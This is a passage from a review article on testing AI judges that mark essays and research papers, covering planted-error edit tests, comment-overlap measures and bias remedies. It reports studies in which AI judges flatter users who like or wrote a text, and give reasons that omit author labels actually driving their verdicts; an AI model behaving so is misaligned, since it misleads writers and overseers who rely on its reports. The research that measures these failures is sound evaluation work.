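Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that the simpler instructions worked better than the rubric, because the judge noticed more of the damage. But without the rubric it also changed far more scores that should have stayed the same. Subtracting $1-S$ from $R$ removes most of the apparent advantage. For long-form writing, the three instructions then score 0.10, 0.14 and 0.11. The rubric scores highest for facts and reasoning, at 0.23 and 0.63 respectively. These figures assume that $S$ is similar for each kind of text. The rubric also used only a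 three-point scale, which makes any change of score less likely.

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) applied the same idea to whole papers. They edited 133 papers to make 391 versions with faulty logic, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or adding a result that the experiments didn't support. Another 540 versions had neutral edits, such as British instead of American spelling. If an AI reviewer detects faulty logic, its reviews should become more critical after the damaging edits than after the neutral ones.

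None of the reviewers Dycke and Gurevych tested showed a significant difference in score, share of positive comments or number of comments about soundness. The models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. To check that their method could detect a difference, they also created artificial reviews that mentioned each planted error and had a lower score. These reviews differed clearly on all three measures.

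There may have been an effect even though the result wasn't significant, because the scores and comments varied a lot even after neutral edits. But with this many versions, the test should have had a good chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so large effects are unlikely. Some of the edits may have been too mild to matter, although human annotators agreed that 90% of those they checked had damaged the paper's soundness.

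### Results from newer models

Newer models find many more planted errors, at least when someone can check the error directly. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a typo or a wrong sign in a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. A panel of three language models decided whether each review mentioned the errors.

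The table shows the percentage of errors that three models found in the astrophysics papers when they had detailed instructions.

| Kind of error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 79.5 | 79.1 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics | 75.6 | 55.0 | 45.2 |
| General problems | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.6 |
| Misrepresented citations | 18.2 | 20.9 | 11.1 |
| All | 61.3 | 53.3 | 37.3 |

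In the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors. Detailed instructions helped some models far more than others. When the prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 still found 60.5% of the errors, but Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 11.9%. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports a similar benefit for two weaker models, which found 12.1% of errors with an ordinary instruction and 22.2% when told to verify the paper.

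Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems flagged in those copies were false alarms, so these systems weren't finding errors simply by flagging everything.

These results look far better than Dycke and Gurevych's, but the two studies measured different things. A review can mention a wrong sign without lowering the paper's score. The errors also differed, and checking a calculation is easier than noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow from the results. *ProReviewer* (2026) gives some idea of how much the kind of error matters. It tested newer systems on 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's damaged papers and counted how often the review listed the planted error as a weakness. Three systems built on Qwen3.5-397B listed it in 15–21% of cases, and the best system listed it in 27%. Running GPT-5.5 on the same papers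 would show whether stronger models still miss these errors.

### Why missing evidence is hard to notice

Deletions are harder for a judge to notice than inserted mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught almost all the errors in an early version, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting important information. GPT-5.5 then caught 71, the most of any single system, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all deletions. One, for example, removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion.

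The percentages depend on how hard the inserted errors are to find, so they don't show what share of natural errors a model would find. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors in 704 comments on the ten papers with extended reasoning off, and 71 errors in 512 comments with it on. The shorter list is clearly better here, but nobody can tell how many of the other comments were wrong without checking them.

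The school-day paragraph without its trial poses the same difficulty. It contains no false statement or contradiction, so a judge that looks only for mistakes will find nothing new. To lower the mark, the judge must notice that the student gives no good evidence for the proposal.

### Damaged essays and stories

Researchers have done less of this testing on student essays. Dev and colleagues tested whether judges noticed rule violations added to records of AI agents at work, but they didn't run the equivalent test on essays. Claude Opus 4.5 caught the violations in 11 of 16 records, and the other three judges caught them in 14. When the edits made the agents follow the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized this in 15 of 16 records and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. With so few records, these differences could easily be chance, but they show why a tester should try both edits that add violations and edits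 that remove them.

Huang and colleagues used a good method for damaging essays. They gave the editing model the exam's description of low-scoring work on one criterion and told it to leave everything else alone. "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" when the target was grammar, and "Three tuors will be given" when it was spelling. A tester could do the same for argument by quoting the rubric's description of a poorly supported essay.

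The tester also has to check that an edit lowers the mark for the quality it damages, rather than marks in general. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, made 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at a particular quality, and found that language models confused the criteria. If deleting evidence lowers the marks for argument, grammar and vocabulary equally, the judge has detected a problem but hasn't identified it as a problem with the argument.

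*Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) describes a way to insert plot holes into existing short stories and ask a model whether each story contradicts itself. The test set also includes intact stories, so a model can't succeed by always reporting a plot hole. A tester could adapt this method to test scoring by asking the model to score the plot before and after the edit.

None of these studies reports both $S$ and $R$ for a leading model marking essays with damaged arguments but intact prose. A school would need that test before trusting a judge's marks for argument.

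## Testing the written comments and the effect of who the author is

A judge can give two versions of an essay the same score but give the writer different advice. An essay with weak evidence and good prose can earn the same 3 out of 5 as one with strong evidence and bad prose. Suppose polishing an essay leaves its score at 3, but the judge now comments on sentence length instead of missing evidence. Comparing only the scores would show no change, even though the writer would have lost the most important comment.

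*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a statistics exam in which students with the same score got different kinds of comments. One student was mainly told which options were right or wrong, while another got advice on which concepts to revisit. Their answers may have differed, so this doesn't prove that the feedback was inconsistent, but it shows that a score doesn't determine what kind of comment a student gets.

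### Comparing the comments on two versions

A language model rarely words its comments the same way twice, even on identical text, so the tester has to compare the points the comments make.

1. Ask the judge for comments on the original and on the edited copy, at least twice each, in new conversations. Ask for the same number of points every time.
2. Break each reply into separate points. "Good example, but explain it" contains two.
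3. Match the points in one reply with points in another that say the same thing about the same part of the text.
4. Calculate how far each pair of replies overlaps.
5. Compare the overlap between versions with the overlap between two replies to the identical text.

If two replies contain $a$ and $b$ points, and $m$ points in one match points in the other, their overlap is

$$O = \frac{2m}{a+b}.$$

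It is 1 if the replies make all the same points and 0 if they have none in common. The excess change in the comments is then

$$C = \frac{O_{\text{original}} + O_{\text{copy}}}{2} - O_{\text{edit}},$$

where $O_{\text{edit}}$ is the average overlap between a reply to the original and a reply to the copy. As with the excess flip rate, this removes the changes that happen without any edit.

Suppose a judge comments twice on the school-day paragraph and twice on its polished version, each time giving a score of 3 out of 5 and making four points.

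| Point | Original, run 1 | Original, run 2 | Polished, run 1 | Polished, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial measured lateness, not learning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Nothing shows that students take in little when they are tired | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Someone would have to supervise the library | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| The school day would end later | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| "Is tired" and "dont" are errors | ✓ | ✓ | | |
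| The paragraph needs a concluding sentence | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| The last sentence is too long | | | ✓ | ✓ |

The two runs on the original share three of their four points, an overlap of 0.75, and the two polished runs also have an overlap of 0.75. The overlap between an original run and a polished run averages only 0.31 across the four pairs. The excess change is therefore 0.75 − 0.31 = 0.44, even though the score stayed the same.

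Some of this change is correct. Polishing fixed the two errors and joined two sentences into a long one, so the comments on those points should differ. Without those two rows, the overlap is 0.67 within a version and 0.42 between versions, an excess of 0.25. Most of the remaining difference comes from two changes that the edit doesn't justify. The complaint about missing support disappeared, though polishing added no support, and a request for a concluding sentence appeared, though the original also lacks one. With only two runs per version, a single point could easily follow this pattern by chance, so a real test needs many essays.

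The overlap also counts every point equally, although a writer needs to hear about the worst fault more than about any minor suggestion. The tester can ask a careful reader to name the worst fault in each essay, then check how often the judge mentions it in each version.

### Splitting and matching the points automatically

Matching comments by hand would take a long time for hundreds of essays. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a method called UniMatch. GPT-5-nano splits the comments into points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then rates the similarity of each pair of points from 0 (irrelevant or contradictory) to 4 (nearly equivalent), based on what part of the writing they address and what they say about it. An algorithm then pairs off the points to maximize the total similarity. The score uses the overlap formula above, with $m$ replaced by the total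 similarity divided by 4, so partial matches get partial credit.

The researchers compared the results of these steps with human judgments. GPT-5-nano's splits agreed with the human ones about as well as two annotators agreed with each other. Gemini's similarity ratings correlated at 0.81 with the average of two annotators, whose own ratings correlated at 0.76. The full method's scores correlated at 0.84 with a writing expert's rankings of 60 pieces of feedback. This last test was fairly easy, because the researchers had picked feedback that scored close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

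Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues used the method to compare models' comments with those of university instructors on 3,499 paragraphs of student writing. GPT-5.1's comments had an overlap of 0.32 with the instructors' when it had to make only the most important point, and 0.14 when it could make any number of points. Because the number of points affects the overlap so much, an edit test should keep it fixed. The low figures don't show that GPT-5.1's comments were wrong or unstable, since a second instructor might also have chosen different points. In an edit test, the tester would use the method to compare the judge's comments on one version with its comments on the other.

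Generic advice can make a judge look steadier than it is. A judge that gave every essay the same four suggestions, such as "add more detail," would have a perfect overlap. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a way to check for this, using reviews of research papers. The overlap between a model's comments and human reviewers' comments was 30.85%. It fell to 0.43% after the researchers shuffled the model's comments among the papers, so the comments were specific to each paper. A tester can similarly check a judge by comparing its comments on unrelated essays.

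In the same study, the model was more likely to raise a point if several human reviewers had raised it. For one group of papers, it raised 15% of the points made by a single reviewer and 39% of those made by three or more. If the points that several people raise are the important ones, a good judge's comments should vary mainly on minor points.

### Telling the judge about the student

A tester can also leave the text alone and change only the information the judge receives about the writer. The judge may then adjust its tone, but its assessment should stay the same.

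In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models, and asked for comments that would help the student revise. In some prompts they added a sentence about the student, for example that the student was an English language learner, Black, or unmotivated. They looked for words that became more or less common in the comments.

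When the prompt described the student as an English learner, the feedback used words like "spelling", "verb" and "tense" more often and "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" less often. The description changed what the feedback covered as well as its tone. A student who is learning English may well want more help with verbs, but the essay's argument needed just as much work whether or not the prompt included that description. Students described as Black got more praise, such as "powerful" and "excellent", and fewer comments with words like "evidence", "claim" and "unclear".

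Tan and colleagues also measured the size of these shifts, but their method exaggerates it. For each description, they picked the 20 words that best distinguished the comments and then counted how much more common those words were in the same comments. The words for English learners rose from 4.9% of the counted words to about 8.7%, but some rise was certain because they had been chosen for being more common. The word lists are better evidence than the percentages, at least for language, achievement and motivation, where 63–72% of the top words were the same for both essay topics. For race and gender, only 24–38% were the same. First names that suggest a race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions.

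Counting words can't show whether a particular student missed out on a particular criticism. That would require matching the points in comments written with the description to those in comments written without it. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so this comparison would be worth doing with a current model.

### Labels that changed the verdict but not the stated reasons

If a judge explained its decisions fully, a tester could find out what influenced it by reading its reasons. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether judges do this by adding invented labels to texts. Judges read two texts, each followed by a sentence about its source, date or author, such as a statement that it was written recently, in 2025. They chose the better text and gave a short reason. They then saw the same two texts in the same order with the labels swapped.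 The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short pieces of creative writing.

The table shows some of the creative writing results. Each number is the percentage of times the judge chose the first text when that text had the favoured label, minus the percentage when it had the other label. The number in brackets is the share of reasons that mentioned the label.

| Judge | 2025 favoured over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated author over uneducated |
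|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

Claude 3 Haiku's 71 means that in at least 71 of the 100 pairs, it chose whichever text had the newer date. It never mentioned the date in its reasons. Repeat variation is unlikely to explain a number this large, because random reversals go in both directions and mostly cancel out in this measure. With only 100 pairs, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

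All six models were already old when the study appeared in February 2026. Claude 3 Haiku, which had the most striking result, came out in March 2024. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how strongly labels affect current judges, but the method would work on any model.

Some labels had little effect. Swapping "male" and "female" moved the choices by at most six points in either direction, and swapping "Black" and "white" by at most eight. When Qwen3 compared answers to factual questions, it mentioned the author's race in 46% of its reasons, even though the label had no consistent effect on its choices. Judges can also fail to mention a label that does influence them.

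Averaged over all the labels, the choices moved by about 23 points for creative writing, where the reasons mentioned the label 2% of the time, and by about 18 points for factual answers, where they mentioned it 10% of the time. Some of the movement for factual answers may be reasonable, because an explanation from 1950 could be out of date and a judge that can't check the facts has some grounds for preferring a newer one. A similar justification is hard to find for short stories.

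Information about the author can also change scores for scientific abstracts. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three smaller models score abstracts on ten criteria covering scientific quality and writing. For 500 abstracts, they added an invented CV that made the first author look either distinguished or undistinguished. They then assigned the names of famous researchers to another 1,000 abstracts. The added information raised some scores and lowered others, and it affected the smaller models less than the larger ones. Sajeva and Merialdo ran each experiment twice and got identical scores, so the changes weren't random variation between runs.

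A CV also makes the prompt longer, which might affect the scores by itself. Comparing the two kinds of CV with each other therefore tests the effect of reputation better than comparing either with no CV.

### "I wrote this" and "I dislike this"

The person asking for feedback is often the author. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for this situation. The model comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, either after a neutral request or after the user says they like it, dislike it or wrote it. The work stays the same, so a consistent difference in the comments must come from what the user said about it.

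In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran the test on GPT-5.4-mini, with and without an instruction to be objective. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the comments after each statement were more positive than the comments after a neutral request. The table leaves out ties, so a statement with no effect would score about 50%.

| User's statement | More positive, no special instruction | More positive, told to be objective |
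|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The user's opinion had a stronger effect than authorship. The objective instruction removed most of the effect of "I really like" but hardly any of the effect of "I really dislike". A writer who lacks confidence in a good draft could therefore get unfairly harsh comments even with the objective instruction. The percentages don't show how large the differences were, or how often the comments were equally positive.

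A model that judges a text more harshly after the user says "I dislike this" may be giving too much weight to weak evidence that the text is bad, rather than trying to please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, make a similar argument about factual questions. They tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The models accepted a false claim more often when it seemed to come from a credible source than when it came from the user. They also accepted the user's false claims about as often whether or not the prompt stated that the user would never see the answer.

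To test whether comments on writing change to please the user or because the user's opinion is treated as evidence of quality, a tester could replace "I really dislike this" with "someone I know really dislikes this". If the comments become just as negative, a tendency to please the user can't be the whole explanation. A change caused by "I wrote this" is harder to justify as a response to evidence, because the statement gives no information about how good the text is.

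A model that resists false claims may still flatter writers. Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 of the billions of weights (internal numbers) in two small, older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both then followed users' wrong answers less often, but their feedback didn't become consistently less positive. In Llama, the measure of positivity fell from 54.5% to 50.0% for arguments and from 46.4% to 42.9% for poems. In Qwen, it rose from 50.0% to 68.2% for arguments but fell from 42.9% to 32.1% for poems. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 22 arguments and 28 poems, in which case Qwen's rise amounts to four arguments.

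Naveed and Fain found a similar split in GPT-5.4-mini. When they instructed it to be strongly sycophantic, it abandoned correct answers far more often, but its comments became more positive after "I really like" in 90.4% of comparisons, slightly less often than with no instruction. How well a model sticks to correct answers is therefore a poor guide to how it comments on a draft.

Newer models may have this problem too. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, on questions about personal decisions. Every model gave more arguments for the option the user already favoured than against it, and newer models did so about as much as older ones. Judging a draft is a different task, but these results are a reason to test current models on writing rather than assume they will pass.

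### Telling a change of tone from a change of verdict

More positive comments aren't necessarily less honest, because a judge can add praise and still list every fault. Five of the ten university writing tutors interviewed in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) described using compliments and encouraging language to build students' confidence. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) argues that counting compliments isn't enough to identify excessive praise, because whether praise is excessive depends on the quality of the work and on what one could expect from the person.

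Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, showed how easily a measure can confuse receptiveness with sycophancy. Receptiveness means showing that one has understood and considered another person's view, whether or not one agrees with it. Their example is a user who likes a bad poem. A receptive and independent model says it can see why the user likes the poem but thinks it has important flaws, while a sycophantic model says it likes the poem too.

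They took comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept cases where the top comment said the poster was. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote each comment to be more receptive without changing its verdict, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. But the rewritten comments scored much higher on a combination of four common measures of sycophancy: validating the user, being indirect, accepting the user's framing, and being positive.

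The positivity measure comes from the test Naveed and Fain used. Their 94.7% could therefore include many cases in which GPT-5.4-mini was more positive about a text without judging it to be better.

However, the verdict in the Reddit study was coarse. A comment can tell someone they were in the wrong while making the offence sound much smaller, and the 97.9% figure wouldn't capture that. Writing feedback leaves even more room for this, because "needs some work" could refer to a few typos or to a missing argument. To separate tone from verdict, a tester should ask for a score and a ranked list of faults along with the comments, and check whether the score or the list changes.

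In a survey of 200 people, participants rated the quality of receptive rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher than that of the originals on a seven-point scale. They also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the rewrites. The preference was just as clear among participants who agreed that the person asking was in the wrong.

Asking a model for a receptive tone can shift its verdict. Isley and colleagues described each conflict once in the user's own words and once in the third person, and measured which version led the model to blame the user less. A score of 0.5 means the perspective made no difference, and a higher score means the model favoured the user. When told to be more receptive, Claude Sonnet 5 moved from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their answer first and then revised its tone, they scored 0.48 and 0.50.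 The same comparison would work for drafts, with "I wrote this" in one request and "a student wrote this" in the other.

### Whether sycophantic feedback produced worse writing

Naveed and Fain also tested whether sycophantic feedback leaves people with worse writing. They had 198 people write two short emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery of headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Each writer then got feedback at least twice from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini (objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, or without a special instruction) and revised their emails. GPT-5.6 Sol scored every draft from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had commented on it.

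The emails improved in every group, by 0.34 points with objective feedback and 0.24 with strongly sycophantic feedback. After allowing for the quality of the first drafts, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups' final emails (p = 0.959). The 95% intervals for comparisons with the ordinary version run from about −0.13 to +0.20 points, so any effect on these emails was probably small. People with the objective version did add more words, 15 on average compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic version.

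This result is reassuring only for simple tasks. A complaint about headphones needs a few facts and a polite request, so even a severe critic would find little to fault. Naveed and Fain themselves suggest that the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. An essay whose main claim lacks evidence would be a better test, because its writer needs to hear unwelcome criticism.

Another weakness is that a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the emails. Such judges often miss changes in substance, so the extra words could have contained improvements that its grades didn't reflect. We also can't tell from the final email whether its writer knew how good it was. Someone who is told that a mediocre email is excellent has been misled, even if their revision turns out as well as anyone else's.

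In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions. On average, they rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it. The Reddit study suggests that the manner matters a great deal, since people there preferred the receptive comments even though the verdict was the same. If that holds for writing, developers who rely on users' ratings may reward flattery when giving the same criticism more considerately would have pleased people too.

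## Correcting a judge that fails, and testing it again

The remedy for a judge that fails an edit test depends on how it failed. The table pairs common failures with remedies that might help.

| Failure | Remedy to try |
|---|---|
| The verdict changes although the text hasn't | Average several runs, or several wordings of the instruction |
| Correcting the grammar raises the mark for argument | Ask for each mark in a separate request |
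| Headings or bold type raise the mark | Strip the layout with a script |
| Polished prose raises the mark for argument | Rewrite every text in one plain style, or retrain the judge |
| Every mark is too low by about the same amount | Subtract the average error |
| Deleting the evidence leaves the mark unchanged | Tell the judge what to check, use a stronger model, or train on damaged texts |

### Telling the judge to ignore style

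Adding a sentence to the instruction is easy, so most testers will try that first. Li and colleagues gave their AI reviewers a strict instruction to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the effects of presentation mostly remained. The table shows how much higher papers scored when a model had raised a feature than when it had lowered that feature.

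| Feature | Ordinary instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty stance | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Technical register | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The gaps for evidence and novelty grew. Li and colleagues conclude only that strictness has no consistent effect, because the results differ between reviewers. But a reviewer that must find concrete evidence might well favour papers that put their evidence up front.

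Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tried a similar instruction on 600 research ideas. A language model rewrote each idea in several styles, such as grand or overconfident, and made versions with richer, emptier or flawed content. Asking judges to consider the influence of style before scoring made little difference on average across four general-purpose judges. The shift in score due to style went from 0.57 to 0.58 points, and the better content scored higher in 55% of pairs, up from 50%.

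Individual judges changed more. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was given only the idea, the instruction cut the shift due to style from 0.49 to 0.26, but the share of pairs in which the judge recognized better content also fell, from 76% to 48%. When it was also given related papers, the shift rose from 0.20 to 0.38 and recognition rose from 40% to 60%. The instruction seems to have made the judge less responsive to both style and content in the first setting and more responsive to both in the second.

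Ji and colleagues also gave judges a note that named the style of each text and warned against rewarding it. The table shows the results for one small judge, Qwen3.5-4B.

| Help given to the judge | Shift due to style | Better content scores higher | Plain strong idea beats persuasive weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 80% | 90% |
| Instruction to consider style | 0.75 | 75% | 77% |
| Note from a general-purpose model | 1.28 | 50% | 100% |
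| Note from a model trained for the purpose | 0.38 | 89% | 95% |

The general-purpose model's notes produced a perfect result in the last column, probably because the judge had started to lower its scores for persuasive style. Style now moved the judge's scores twice as far as before. The specially trained model did much better, but it may do worse on other styles if it learned from the same fixed list that the test used.

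Telling a judge what to look for has worked better than telling it what to ignore. Detailed reviewing instructions helped Claude Opus 4.7 find many more of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues had planted. Jadhav and colleagues' judges, however, took points off informal essays despite an explicit instruction not to.

### Asking for each mark separately

When a judge gives several marks in one reply, they may all reflect the same general impression, an effect testing specialists call a halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured the halo on Portuguese exam essays as the correlation left between marks for different criteria after allowing for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. Asking for each of the five marks in a separate request cut the median correlation across six cheap models from 0.31 to 0.16, though one of the six didn't improve.

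Some halo effect may be normal. When judges and two trained people marked the same English essays on the same criteria, one of the two people showed a halo effect at least as strong as any judge's.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared the marks of five open models with human marks. On one set of essays by learners of English, Llama 3.1 70B on average marked language 0.50 points too low on a scale from 1 to 5, organization 0.24 too low and content 0.18 too high. Its low language marks therefore didn't lower its content marks overall. But the model could still have given lower content marks to the essays with the worst grammar, which an average over all essays can't show.

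The study also gives an indirect reason to mark each criterion separately. When the model gave one overall mark, a full rubric raised its agreement with people from a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60. When it marked six criteria at once, agreement fell from 0.32 with only the criteria's names to 0.24 with the full rubric. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the long descriptions interfere with one another.

An edit test can directly measure how much the language mark leaks into the content mark. The tester corrects only the language errors, asks for the two marks in separate requests, and compares their gains. If the language mark rises by 1.0 points and the content mark by 0.3, the leak is 30%, less any part of the content gain that human readers also see.

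In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) found that scoring each quality of a chatbot answer separately significantly improved models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

### Subtracting the average error

Kucia and colleagues recommend having people mark a small set of essays, measuring the judge's average error on each criterion, and subtracting that error from the judge's scores. For one collection of learners' essays, five were usually enough to show that a model was too harsh. Detecting smaller errors took far more essays, up to 1,460.

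In *LLM Judges as Raters*, this correction used 100 essays that people had marked and reduced the typical error from 191 points out of 1,000 to 160. At a pass mark of 600, one very harsh judge had wrongly failed 56% of all essays. The correction cut that to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

A school may want this correction anyway, but it can't help a judge pass an edit test. It shifts the marks for both versions equally, so a judge that gave polished essays an extra half point will still do so after the correction.

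### What averaging can remove

Suppose a judge scores an original and its edited copy in run $k$. The difference between the scores has three parts:

$$J_k(Tx,c)-J_k(x,c)=\tau+p+e_k.$$

Here $\tau$ is the score change the edit deserves, $p$ is the judge's undeserved preference for the edited version, and $e_k$ is random variation. Averaging over $K$ runs divides the variance of the random part by $K$ but does not change $p$. In the earlier invented example, polishing added 0.25 points and repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.5. The random part of the difference has a standard deviation of 0.71 with one run per version and 0.14 with 25, but the expected gain from polishing is 0.25 in both cases.

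Real judges show the same pattern in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Nine of the twelve judges were consistent enough after one run, and the other three after two. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's marks differed more from a trained marker's than those of a second trained marker did.

Averaging over several wordings of the instruction removes a little more of the preference. It cancels any differences in the preference's strength between wordings, but leaves the part that all the wordings share. Averaging over models that share a preference, like Li and colleagues' five reviewers, also leaves the shared part.

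*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording across 825 conditions, combining 33 evaluation tasks, five models and five wordings of each instruction. Repeated verdicts from an identical instruction had a kappa of 0.89 at a temperature near zero. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.24 by one calculation and 0.40 by another, while people given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. But at a temperature of 0.7, repeating an identical instruction gave only 0.39, so some judges may vary about as much without any rewording.

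Subasic and colleagues then compared ways of combining the five verdicts, using correlation with human scores.

| Method | Comparing texts with a reference | Conversations | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording only | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average of five wordings | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Verdict that more than half the wordings share | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The shared verdict, or the average if there is none | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

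They favour the shared verdict, which has the highest correlations. But that method seems to leave out the texts on which the wordings disagree, which are presumably the hardest to judge. Using the average for those texts gives worse results than plain averaging in two of the three columns. On scales with more than two levels, only 59% of texts had a shared verdict, and a school can't leave the other 41% unmarked. Plain averaging looks like the better choice for marking.

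Using five wordings costs five times as much as using one. To save money, Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether the first verdict would match the shared verdict, and requested more verdicts only when it predicted a mismatch. They report that this selective averaging recovers 86% of the full method's decisions with an average of 1.99 requests per text instead of five.

The average of 1.99 requests is probably too low for essay marking. The calculation applies the small model's 69% success rate to all texts, although that rate comes only from texts whose first verdict is stable. On scales with more than two levels, the first verdict matched the shared one only 44% of the time. If the small model's error rates are the same on those scales, the average would be about three requests.

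Subasic and colleagues also didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so some of the benefit may come from repetition alone. They didn't edit the texts either, so the study doesn't show whether averaging reduces a preference for polish.

### Rewriting every text in one plain style

If polish affects the mark for argument, one solution is to give every text the same polish before the judge sees it. The safest way is to change only the layout. Soumik found that four of five judges strongly preferred answers with headings, bold type and lists to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. A script can strip bold type without changing any words, but turning lists into prose takes more care.

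A more extensive correction is to rewrite the prose. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested this on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It reports that putting both models' answers into one style cut Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference from 18.7% to 7.2%. In another experiment, with Qwen2.5 7B, self-preference fell only from 8.4% to 5.9%. The remaining preference may come from the content.

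When two answers differ in a single fact, a model can rewrite them to be identical except for that fact, as in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), but essays differ in too many ways for this to work.

Rewriting also removes any merit in the style. A plain version of the school-day paragraph would have no grammatical errors, so it would be useless for marking grammar. A plain version of a story would be equally useless for marking, because a story's voice matters. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when models rewrote personal stories, the stories lost first-person pronouns and read more like documents. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by only about a third. A tester can avoid this problem by using the original for the language marks and the plain version for the argument mark.

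The plain version may also change the argument, as any rewrite by a model can. In *Voice Under Revision*, informal texts changed more than formal ones, so a model is most likely to misrepresent the students this remedy is meant to protect.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) has a good design for detecting such damage, which it applies to decisions about consumer complaints. A model rewrites each complaint in one plain style, or in three styles whose results are then averaged. The experiment includes versions of the complaints with stronger facts, $x^+$, and weaker facts, $x^-$. If $N$ is the rewriting step, the share of the judge's sensitivity to the facts that survives is

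$$\frac{J(N(x^+),c)-J(N(x^-),c)}{J(x^+,c)-J(x^-,c)}.$$

The value is near 1 if the judge still distinguishes strong cases from weak ones as well as before, and near 0 if the rewriting has removed the relevant differences between cases along with the irrelevant ones.

### Training a judge to score paraphrases alike

Developers who can retrain a judge can teach it invariance directly. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model on answers $y$ that people had scored $s$, together with a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of each answer. Training minimized the average of

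$$(J(y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(J(y)-J(\tilde y))^2.$$

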